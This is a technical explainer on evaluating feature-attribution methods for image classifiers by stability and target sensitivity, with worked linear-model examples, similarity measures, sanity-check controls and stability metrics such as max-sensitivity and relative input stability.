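# Stability and target sensitivity as criteria for evaluating feature-attribution explanations

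## Attribution maps and the two criteria

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number for its contribution to that output. If the input is a photograph and the output is the model's score for the class "dog", the features are pixels, and people usually view the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation. One paper in three supported its method with anecdotal evidence alone, meaning a few examples that look convincing.

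Looking convincing is a weak test of an attribution map, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Researchers therefore check attribution methods against properties that a good map should have.

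One such property is stability, meaning that the scores should change little when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that people may distrust explanations that differ between nearly identical inputs, and that such explanations may also be easier to attack. Another is target sensitivity, meaning that the scores should change when the output being explained changes. Without it, a heatmap for "dog" might do little more than outline whatever the photograph contains.

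### The map as a function of input and target

A classifier with $d$ input features and $C$ classes maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to one score per class, $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, and the softmax function, $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, turns them into probabilities. The target is the output chosen for explanation, usually the logit of a single class. That class need not be the one the model predicts. For example, when a model labels a photograph "dog", one can still ask which pixels count towards "cat".

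An attribution map is a vector with one score per feature. In the notation of Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, it reads

$$R^c(x) = \big(R^c_1(x), \dots, R^c_d(x)\big),$$

where $c$ is the target. A positive score marks a feature that raises the target, and a negative score marks one that suppresses it. The map depends on both $x$ and $c$, and each criterion varies one of them. For stability, hold $c$ fixed, move $x$ a little, and see how little the map changes. For target sensitivity, hold $x$ fixed, switch $c$, and see how far the map changes in the right way.

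### Five attribution methods

The simplest map is the gradient,

$$R^c_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the rate at which the target logit rises as feature $i$ increases. Some versions take the absolute value and so lose the distinction between support and suppression.

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's actual value:

$$R^c_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

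The two maps are useful for different questions, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. Suppose that two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$ grow to a total of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ in ten years. The gradient is about ten times as large for the second investment, which is the relevant comparison when deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the investor started with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which correctly shows that most of the final capital came from the first.

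Integrated gradients (IG) starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference input such as a black image:

$$R^c_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient for each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. The baseline helps define what the attributions explain, so changing it can change them. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1.

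SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$R^c_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s^2 I)} \left[ \frac{\partial S_c(x + \epsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

The smoothing width $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Under mild conditions, this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the logit. A common variant averages absolute values instead, and Sarpong and Commey note that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

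Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It gives the target unit a relevance equal to its logit and all other output units a relevance of zero, then applies a rule such as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

at each layer, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. Each unit thus passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by numbers near zero. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

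Ancona and colleagues proved that, despite their different formulas, LRP with the ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input when ε is negligible and the network's only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A finding about "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the map.

### Completeness

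A map is complete if its scores add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} R^c_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x}).$$

The literature also calls this property "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". IG has it because integrating a derivative along a path from $\bar{x}$ to $x$ gives the total change between the endpoints. LRP has it in the form $\sum_i R^c_i(x) = S_c(x)$ as long as every layer passes down all the relevance it received. This condition fails to the extent that bias terms or the stabilising constant absorb some of the relevance. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are not complete in general.

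Sarpong and Commey list gradient times input as complete only for linear models, which seems too strict. The results of Ancona and colleagues imply that it is also complete for ReLU networks without bias terms. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its logits by the same factor, so the sum of $x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$ equals $S_c(x)$.

### Both criteria on a linear model

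A model with two features and two classes, A and B, is enough to show what the criteria amount to. Let

$$S_A(x) = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad S_B(x) = x_1 + 2x_2,$$

and let the input be $x = (2, 1)$. The logits are 5 and 4, so the model predicts A. The five methods produce only two different maps per target:

| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input, IG from a zero baseline, LRP with the basic rule | (6, −1) | (2, 2) |

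The maps in the lower row are complete: 6 − 1 = 5 and 2 + 2 = 4. The three methods coincide because the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, all of which multiply by the input, agree on every linear model.

Both maps are stable when the target is fixed at A. The gradient is (3, −1) at every input. If the input shifts by $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, gradient times input shifts by $(3\delta_1, -\delta_2)$, which is at most three times as long as the input shift. Stability is not guaranteed for deep networks, because their gradients can vary sharply between neighbouring points even where the logit hardly changes.

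Now hold the input at (2, 1) and switch the target from A to B. The difference between the two gradient-times-input maps is (4, −3). Feature 1 favours A over B by 4, feature 2 favours B over A by 3, and the sum, 1, is exactly the margin by which the model prefers A. Here "the right way" has a precise meaning, because the difference follows from the weights:

$$R^A_i(x) - R^B_i(x) = (w_{Ai} - w_{Bi})\, x_i .$$

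More change between maps is therefore not always better. If A and B had the same weights, identical maps would be correct, and a method that gave different ones would show a distinction that is not in the model. Real networks have no such formula to check against, which is much of the reason target sensitivity is hard to measure.

### Why each criterion is worthless alone

A method that returns the map (1, 1) for every input and every target is perfectly stable but gives no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues note that "a trivial constant explanation" minimises max-sensitivity, their own measure of instability. Requiring completeness does little to prevent such uninformative maps. Dividing each logit evenly among the features gives (2.5, 2.5) for A and (2, 2) for B. These maps have the correct sums, but they are the same up to scale and single out no feature. Maeß, Montavon and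 colleagues (2025) use this uniform map in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* to argue that stability cannot guarantee a good explanation.

A method can fail in the opposite way by generating new random noise for each target without using the model. Its maps differ between targets about as much as maps can. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and two independent noise maps of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.003 of zero. A test that gives a high score for any difference between targets would rank this method near the top. On the linear model, though, the difference between its two maps would equal (4, −3) only by chance.

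A method can be both stable and target-sensitive without carrying any information about the model, at least if target sensitivity means only that the map differs between targets. For example, a method could store one noise map per class and return the map for class $c$ whatever the input. Its map would never change with the input and always change with the target. The map therefore has to change with the target in the right way, and both criteria need an accompanying check of faithfulness, meaning how well the map reflects what the output depends on. Nauta and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a related test, which randomises the model's weights and looks for a change in the map. They conclude that a change is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

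Yeh and colleagues therefore pair their instability measure with "infidelity". A map implies how much the output should change when the input is perturbed, and infidelity is the expected squared difference between that change and the actual change. On the linear model, the gradient has zero infidelity, while the constant map and the stored noise maps have positive infidelity for any varied set of perturbations.

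### The names and their history

"Sensitivity" is an especially confusing term in this literature because papers disagree on whether it is desirable. Yeh and colleagues want it to be low, since they define it as the degree to which insignificant changes in the input affect the explanation, whereas Maeß and colleagues want it to be high because they use it for the explanation's response to a change in output.

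The IG literature uses "sensitivity" in a third sense, for a pair of axioms about individual features. Under Sensitivity-(a), if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Under Sensitivity-(b), a feature on which the function does not depend must receive a score of zero. Neither axiom involves a nearby input or a second target, but they are still useful here because the constant map (1, 1) violates Sensitivity-(b) whenever the model ignores a feature. Ancona and colleagues added "Sensitivity-n", which holds when the scores of any $n$ features sum to the change in output from removing those features. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness.

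Nauta and colleagues found that stability is also called "sensitivity" and "robustness". It can also be confused with agreement between repeated runs on an unchanged input, which reviewers usually call "consistency". That agreement can matter for SmoothGrad because it draws random noise. It is safest to state what is being changed, which is the input for stability and the target for target sensitivity.

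In their review, Nauta and colleagues sorted the qualities of a good explanation into twelve properties, which include both ideas. "Continuity" means that small variations of the input, for which the model's response is nearly identical, should not change the explanation much. The condition on the model's response matters because a map ought to change if the model's output has changed. "Contrastivity" concerns how well an explanation distinguishes the target from other targets or events. It draws on Miller's argument that one should explain an event relative to some other event that did not occur.

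Both properties are broader than the two criteria. Contrastivity, for instance, also covers whether a second model can recover the class from the explanation alone. But the review lists "Stability for Slight Variations" and "Target Sensitivity" among the evaluation methods under these headings, so both names were in use by 2022. The review cites 19 papers that applied the stability test but only six that applied the target test, all six on heatmaps.

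That imbalance persists in a later review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which groups the metrics from 362 publications under seven desiderata. These include continuity but not contrastivity. A group of metrics named "output contrastivity" appears under plausibility, the agreement of an explanation with human expectations. This placement is odd given the linear model, where the maps for A and B must differ because the weights differ, whatever a viewer expects to see.

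Maeß and colleagues argued that stability and target sensitivity are distinct factors of explanation quality, and that common evaluation scores reward both without separating them. They define both using the singular values of a matrix that holds the attribution maps for all outputs at one input. Their "stability" differs from stability under input changes, because the matrix contains no maps for neighbouring inputs.

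## Choosing the output, the scaling and the control maps

Before measuring stability or target sensitivity, a researcher must decide which output to explain, whether to keep the signs of the attributions, how to scale the maps and how to compare them. Any of these choices can reverse a result. The researcher also needs control maps, which show what score a method would get if it ignored the model or if the model had learned nothing.

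### Logits or probabilities

The target can be a class's logit or its softmax probability. Raising logit $c$ raises the probability $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1 - p_c)$, and raising any other logit $k$ lowers it at the rate $p_c p_k$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k \Big).$$

The probability map is $p_c$ times the difference between the logit map for $c$ and a weighted average of the logit maps for all classes. A feature that raises every logit equally therefore gets a score of zero.

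With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula reduces to

$$\nabla p_A = p_A\, p_B \,(\nabla S_A - \nabla S_B) = -\nabla p_B .$$

With two classes, the probability gradients for A and B are exact negatives of each other. In the linear model of the previous section, at the input (2, 1), the logit gradients are (3, −1) for A and (1, 2) for B, and the probability of A is 0.73. The probability gradients are therefore (0.39, −0.59) for A and (−0.39, 0.59) for B. Taking absolute values makes them identical, so a test on absolute maps would show no target sensitivity, although nothing is wrong with the method or the model. With more classes, the maps are no longer exact negatives, but the maps for two classes come close when those classes share nearly all the probability.

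Logits avoid this problem, but their gradients can change without changing the model's probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $S_c(x)$ leaves all softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

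The effect on target sensitivity can be large. Adding $g(x) = 20x_1$ to both logits of the linear model changes the gradients to (23, −1) and (21, 2). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.14 to 0.99, but the model's predictions don't change.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late convolutional layer. With logits as targets, the heatmaps for "soccer ball" and "maze" both highlighted the top-left corner. The alteration did not change the heatmaps when probabilities were the targets. The logit heatmaps are arguably correct, since the altered logits do depend on that corner, but they don't help explain why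 the model prefers one class to another.

Nobody would make such a change by accident, but training does not prevent or remove a component shared by all the logits, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret try to explain why logit gradients nevertheless look sensible in ordinary networks. They treat each logit as an implicit model of what images of that class look like. In their experiments, training that brought this model closer to the real data made the gradients more structured, and training that moved it away made them less structured. If they are right, a logit map may partly reflect what makes an image typical of its class, which is different from what separates the class from others.

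The main argument for logits is that probability gradients vanish when the model is confident. At $p_A = 0.999$, the factor $p_A p_B$ is about 0.001. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, therefore suggest logits for methods prone to this problem, such as Grad-CAM. They prefer probabilities for integrated gradients, which also collects gradients where the model is less certain. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 methods on eight datasets and treated the logits as the model's output throughout.

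Saturation also affects stability. If the input of the linear model moves from (2, 1) to (2.2, 0.8), the logit gradients stay the same. But the margin between the logits grows from 1 to 2, and the probability gradients shrink by almost half. A raw distance between the probability gradients would count this as instability, though the relative importance of the two features has not changed.

The logarithm of the probability is a useful compromise. Its gradient is the expression in brackets above, without the factor $p_c$. This gradient still vanishes as the target's probability approaches 1, but not when the target is an unlikely class, which is often the case after switching targets. For the plain gradient, replacing the probability with its logarithm changes only the length of the map. For SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, it can also change the direction, because these methods average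 over points with different values of $p_c$. Consistent with this, in an example from Lerma and Lucas, using log-probabilities made almost no visible difference to Grad-CAM but changed the heatmap of a variant that integrates along a path.

Another option is to explain the difference between two logits, $S_A - S_B$. Its gradient, (2, −3) in the linear model, does not depend on $g$ and does not vanish when the model is confident, but one must choose the second class. For a general test of target sensitivity, it seems sensible to report results for both logits and log-probabilities. If the maps for different targets look alike only when computed from logits, a shared component is the likely reason.

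### Signed or absolute scores

The meaning of a score's sign depends on the attribution method. In a gradient map, a negative score means that brightening the pixel would lower the target. The pixels of a black dog may well have negative scores even though the model relies on them to recognise the dog, which is a reason to use absolute values if the aim is to show where the model is responsive. In gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for the target and evidence against it.

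Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured this loss in *FunnyBirds*, using synthetic birds with known parts to test whether maps for different classes highlight the parts belonging to each class. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5 on this test, which they call contrastivity. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on a vision transformer. They hypothesize that negative attributions help to identify regions that do not belong to the class. Absolute values slightly improved another of their scores, which measures whether a map picks out all the relevant parts and only those, so the better choice depends partly on which property one is testing.

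Yeh and colleagues found a larger effect when they randomized the weights of a ResNet-50's final layer. The table gives the rank correlations between the maps before and after, where a lower value means the map changed more.

| Method | Signed maps | Absolute maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Even the ranking of the methods depends on whether the signs are kept. Of the three methods, SmoothGrad changed the most when Yeh and colleagues kept the signs and the least when they dropped them.

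These figures are also relevant to target sensitivity, because randomizing the final layer resembles switching to a random target. Each logit becomes a random combination of the same features in the layer below. A pixel that strongly affects those features tends to get a large score for many such combinations, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The maps therefore have similar magnitudes, and much of the difference between them is in the signs, which taking absolute values removes.

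Some researchers set negative scores to zero instead. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, did so before comparing maps with regions that radiologists had marked, reasoning that positive scores are the ones associated with the predicted class. The cosine similarity between the linear model's two probability maps is −1 with signs kept, 1 with absolute values and 0 with negative scores set to zero.

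Each pixel in a colour image has three scores, and how they are combined also determines whether the map keeps its sign. Averaging them keeps a sign but lets opposite scores cancel. Taking their largest absolute value or their Euclidean length removes the sign, even if the researcher never decided to use absolute maps.

### Scaling and distance

Suppose that a method gives these two maps for an image of five pixels:

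$$u = (10, 1, 2, 3, 4), \qquad v = (20, 8, 6, 4, 2).$$

Both single out the first pixel, but they rank the other four in opposite orders, and $v$ is exactly twice as long as $u$.

Euclidean distance is the length of $u - v$. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the maps and ignores their lengths. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, and top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing, compares means, variances and covariance:

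$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v) = \frac{2 m_u m_v + C_1}{m_u^2 + m_v^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(u,v) + C_2}{\mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v) + C_2},$$

where $m_u$ and $m_v$ are the means and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Software normally computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results. The values below use a single window and ignore the constants.

| Measure | Original maps | Both scaled to length 1 | Identical maps |
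|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 13.0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1 |

The maps $u$ and $v$ agree perfectly by top-1 overlap, are very similar by cosine similarity, and are unrelated by rank correlation. If they came from neighbouring inputs, the method would look stable by cosine similarity and unstable by rank correlation. If they came from two targets, it would look insensitive to the target by cosine similarity and sensitive to it by rank correlation.

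The measures disagree because they weight pixels differently. A few large scores dominate cosine similarity. Rank correlation weights every pixel equally, including the thousands in a typical image whose scores are close to zero and whose order may be mostly noise. Top-$k$ overlap suits a user who will look only at the highest-scoring region, but it changes with $k$. SSIM is sensitive to spatial layout, so it may be closer to what a viewer notices, but it depends on the window size and the constants.

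Gevaert and colleagues scaled each map to unit norm before computing max-sensitivity, so that methods with large attribution scores would not look less stable for that reason alone. For two maps of unit length, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so distance and cosine similarity rank pairs of maps the same way, from most to least alike.

Many researchers divide by the largest absolute score instead, which is convenient for display. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that this makes the scale of the whole map depend on one extreme pixel. They divide by the root mean square of the scores. They do not subtract the mean, because in the methods they consider a score of zero means no contribution, and subtracting the mean would give those pixels a nonzero score whenever the mean is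 not zero.

Neither raw nor scaled distances are enough to measure target sensitivity. Raw Euclidean distance treats two maps as different even when they differ only in scale. Scaled distances avoid that error, but adding the same function to all logits can distort them. For example, adding $20x_1$ to both logits of the linear model raises the cosine similarity between their gradients to 0.99, while the raw difference between the gradients remains (2, −3). Reporting both distances makes either problem visible.

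None of these measures solves the problem of noise. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps that do not covary negatively with the original, a map with zero covariance has the lowest expected SSIM and rank correlation and, after their scaling, the highest expected squared distance. A map of pure noise therefore appears to have changed most.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) warn in *SAM* that denoising attribution maps can make different classifiers look alike. They compared SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradients from a version trained to resist adversarial noise. Averaging over more noisy copies raised the SSIM between the two networks' maps by a factor of up to about 1.4. Their concern is fair, but their sample contained only images that both networks classify correctly, so some of the added similarity may reflect image regions that both rely on.

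### An edge detector as a control

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses neither the model nor the target, so its target sensitivity is exactly zero. It is a more demanding control than a constant map because its output varies from image to image and can easily be mistaken for an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge maps with attribution maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, and found some of them strikingly similar. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, and from methods derived from it.

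An edge detector can also be very stable. If it is a linear filter, its output changes in proportion to the change in the input. Testing it with the same perturbations and distance measure as the method under test shows how much stability is possible from the image alone. If a method is as stable as the edge detector and its maps resemble edges whatever the target, it is probably stable because its maps don't depend on the model.

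### A network with random weights as a control

The other control applies the same attribution method to a network of the same architecture with random weights. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the trained weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. If a method explains what a model has learned, its maps in all these cases should differ from those for the normally trained network.

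The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. Signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but absolute rank correlation and SSIM stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible. One reason is that both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero whether or not the network is trained.

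The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing because its maps change heavily, but notes that they come to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change when the weights are randomised. Besides the problem of noise, they argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower layers and $g$ the randomised upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps kept some of their structure, and uniform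 areas such as the surface of a lake still received low scores.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues considered a unit with random weights that receives two groups containing the same number of activations, where every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. They proved that if the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group outweighs it is at most about 3%. Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should not have changed completely.

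In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomisation but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding regions whose blurring lowers the model's output. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about $g(\phi(x))$ holds for any faithful method. They concede that blurring is also flawed, because it produces images unlike those the model was trained on.

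Other critics question how far a single result generalises. Binder and colleagues cite Yona and Greenfeld, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who found that the same method can do well or badly depending on the task and the model. On balance, the test seems useful for rejecting methods whose maps ignore the weights, such as Guided Backpropagation, but not for ranking the methods that pass. Gevaert and colleagues likewise describe it as a pass/fail check and left it out of their benchmark.

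The target-switching test can also be run on the random network. Its class logits come from independently drawn weights, so they differ from each other, and a correct method should give clearly different maps for different classes. A trained network may well produce more similar maps, such as for two dog breeds that it recognises by many of the same features. If a method scores as high on the random network as on the trained one, the score is not evidence that its maps show what the model has learned about the classes.

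## Measuring stability under small input changes

A stability test compares the attribution map for an input with the maps for slightly altered copies of that input. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of perturbation, such as random noise or a small rotation, and a radius $r$ that limits its size.
2. Fix the target, normally the class that the model predicts for the original input.
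3. Perturb the input many times and discard the copies for which the model predicts a different class.
4. Compute the map for the fixed target on each remaining copy, and its distance from the original map.
5. Average the distances, or take the largest.

The right perturbation depends on the data. Adding equal noise to every feature is reasonable for pixels but not for a table whose columns have different units. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in networks of connected devices, therefore scales the noise for each traffic statistic to 1% of its interquartile range. Even scaled noise makes little sense for categorical features. For a data set of criminal defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, instead compared each record with real records within a given radius.

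The second step is easy to get wrong because a program may explain whichever class the model currently predicts. Take the linear model from the first section, with $S_A = 3x_1 - x_2$ and $S_B = x_1 + 2x_2$, and move the input from (2, 1) to (1.7, 1.3). The prediction switches from A to B. The gradient map for A is perfectly stable at (3, −1), but a program that follows the prediction returns (1, 2) for the new input and records a distance of 3.6 between the two maps. This error favours methods that ignore the target, since their maps stay the same when the prediction switches.

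The third step removes cases in which the map may have changed because the prediction did. There can be many of these. When Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise to an image in *Rethinking Robustness*, the model misclassified about half of the copies at an amplitude of 0.05 and 85% at 0.06. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* uses a stricter filter that also requires the model's confidence to stay similar.

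Whether to report the average or the maximum change depends on how the explanation will be used. An average describes what a user will typically see. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), for example, scores the drift of a map under small Gaussian noise on a scale where 1 means no drift. A maximum is more relevant if someone might choose the perturbation deliberately. However, it tends to grow with the number of perturbed copies tested, so two maxima are comparable only if they come from equally thorough searches.

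### Lipschitz ratio, max-sensitivity and relative stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the map by the change in the input and take the largest ratio in the neighbourhood:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|R^c(x') - R^c(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

This is the local Lipschitz estimate. They set $r$ to 0.1 and searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide where to look next. In one case, the search found two nearly indistinguishable photographs that a network labelled "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, although their gradient maps looked very different. No value of the ratio is good or bad in itself, so they used it only to compare methods.

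Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, leaves out the division:

$$M(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|R^c(x') - R^c(x)\|.$$

It follows that $M(x) \le r\,L(x)$, so a bound on the Lipschitz ratio also bounds max-sensitivity. The reverse does not hold, as an example below shows. Neither formula requires the prediction to stay the same.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, do include that condition. They also express the change in the map as a relative change. Their relative input stability is

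$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{R^c(x') - R^c(x)}{R^c(x)} \right\|}{\left\| \dfrac{x' - x}{x} \right\|},$$

where the inner divisions are feature by feature and a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Relative representation stability replaces the denominator with the relative change in the model's internal activations. Relative output stability replaces it with the change in the logits, which they do not convert to a relative change. Despite the names, high values of all three mean that the map is unstable.

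Relative changes allow comparisons between methods whose scores differ in size, but dividing feature by feature gives great weight to scores near zero. If a map changes from (10, 0.01) to (10, 0.02), the second score doubles and the numerator is 1. Dividing the length of the change by the length of the whole map gives 0.001 instead. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses the whole-map version under the same name, so the figures in the two papers are not comparable.

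The results of Myana and colleagues also show how much the size of the scores can affect measured stability. They propose a variant of integrated gradients that spreads the attribution more evenly over the pixels. On the image classifier ResNet101, the variant's max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than that of ordinary integrated gradients, but its relative input stability is only 28 times lower. Most of the 8,000-fold reduction therefore seems to come from the variant's smaller scores. On the same network, SmoothGrad has a lower max-sensitivity than integrated gradients (0.14 against 0.69) but a higher relative input stability (102 against 30), so the ranking of these two standard methods reverses between the measures.

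### A function with one kink

The function $f(x) = \max(0, x - 1)$ has one feature and one output, so there is no target to choose. Its gradient map is 0 below $x = 1$ and 1 above it. At the kink, software normally returns 0.

Let the radius be 0.1 and let $x$ lie slightly above 1. The nearest input with a different map is $x' = 1$, at a distance of $x - 1$. The map changes by 1 over that distance, so the Lipschitz ratio is $1/(x - 1)$, which grows without bound as $x$ approaches 1. Max-sensitivity stays at 1 because the map cannot change by more than 1.

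| $x$ | Lipschitz ratio | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability | Relative output stability | Relative representation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1 |

Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because the Lipschitz ratio of a gradient map can be infinite in a ReLU network, whereas max-sensitivity is finite whenever the scores are bounded. When the ratio is infinite, an estimate of it mostly reflects how close the search came to a point where the gradient jumps.

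Max-sensitivity depends heavily on the radius. At $x = 1.05$, it is 1 for a radius of 0.1 but 0 for a radius of 0.04. It also does not distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual change of the same size. It seems best to report it for several radii.

The last two columns of the table give different results for the same event. If we treat the ReLU unit as the model's internal representation, its activation equals the output. As $x'$ falls to 1, the activation drops from $x - 1$ to 0. This absolute change is tiny, so relative output stability becomes very large, which indicates an unstable map. The relative change is 100%, so relative representation stability stays at 1, which means that the map changed exactly as much as the model did.

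The kink is a problem for the gradient but not for every method. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, the integrated-gradients score must equal $f(x)$ by completeness, so its Lipschitz ratio never exceeds 1.

### Random sampling and worst-case search

Max-sensitivity is a maximum over infinitely many inputs, which Yeh and colleagues estimate by drawing inputs at random. The largest change in the explanation among these draws cannot exceed the true maximum, so the estimate is a lower bound. Sampling can therefore show that a method is unstable but cannot rule it out, because the draws may miss the inputs where the explanation changes most.

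For images, the bound can be very loose. A ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, w \cdot x - b)$ from a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights. If these all have the same magnitude, uniform random noise of up to $\pm r$ on each value partly cancels in the sum $w \cdot x$. Noise of size $r$ on every value, with signs that match the weights, does not cancel, and it moves the sum by 672 times the standard deviation that the random noise produces. Fifty random draws typically move the sum a little over two standard deviations in a given direction. A deliberate perturbation can therefore easily reach a kink ten standard deviations away, but random sampling will almost never find it.

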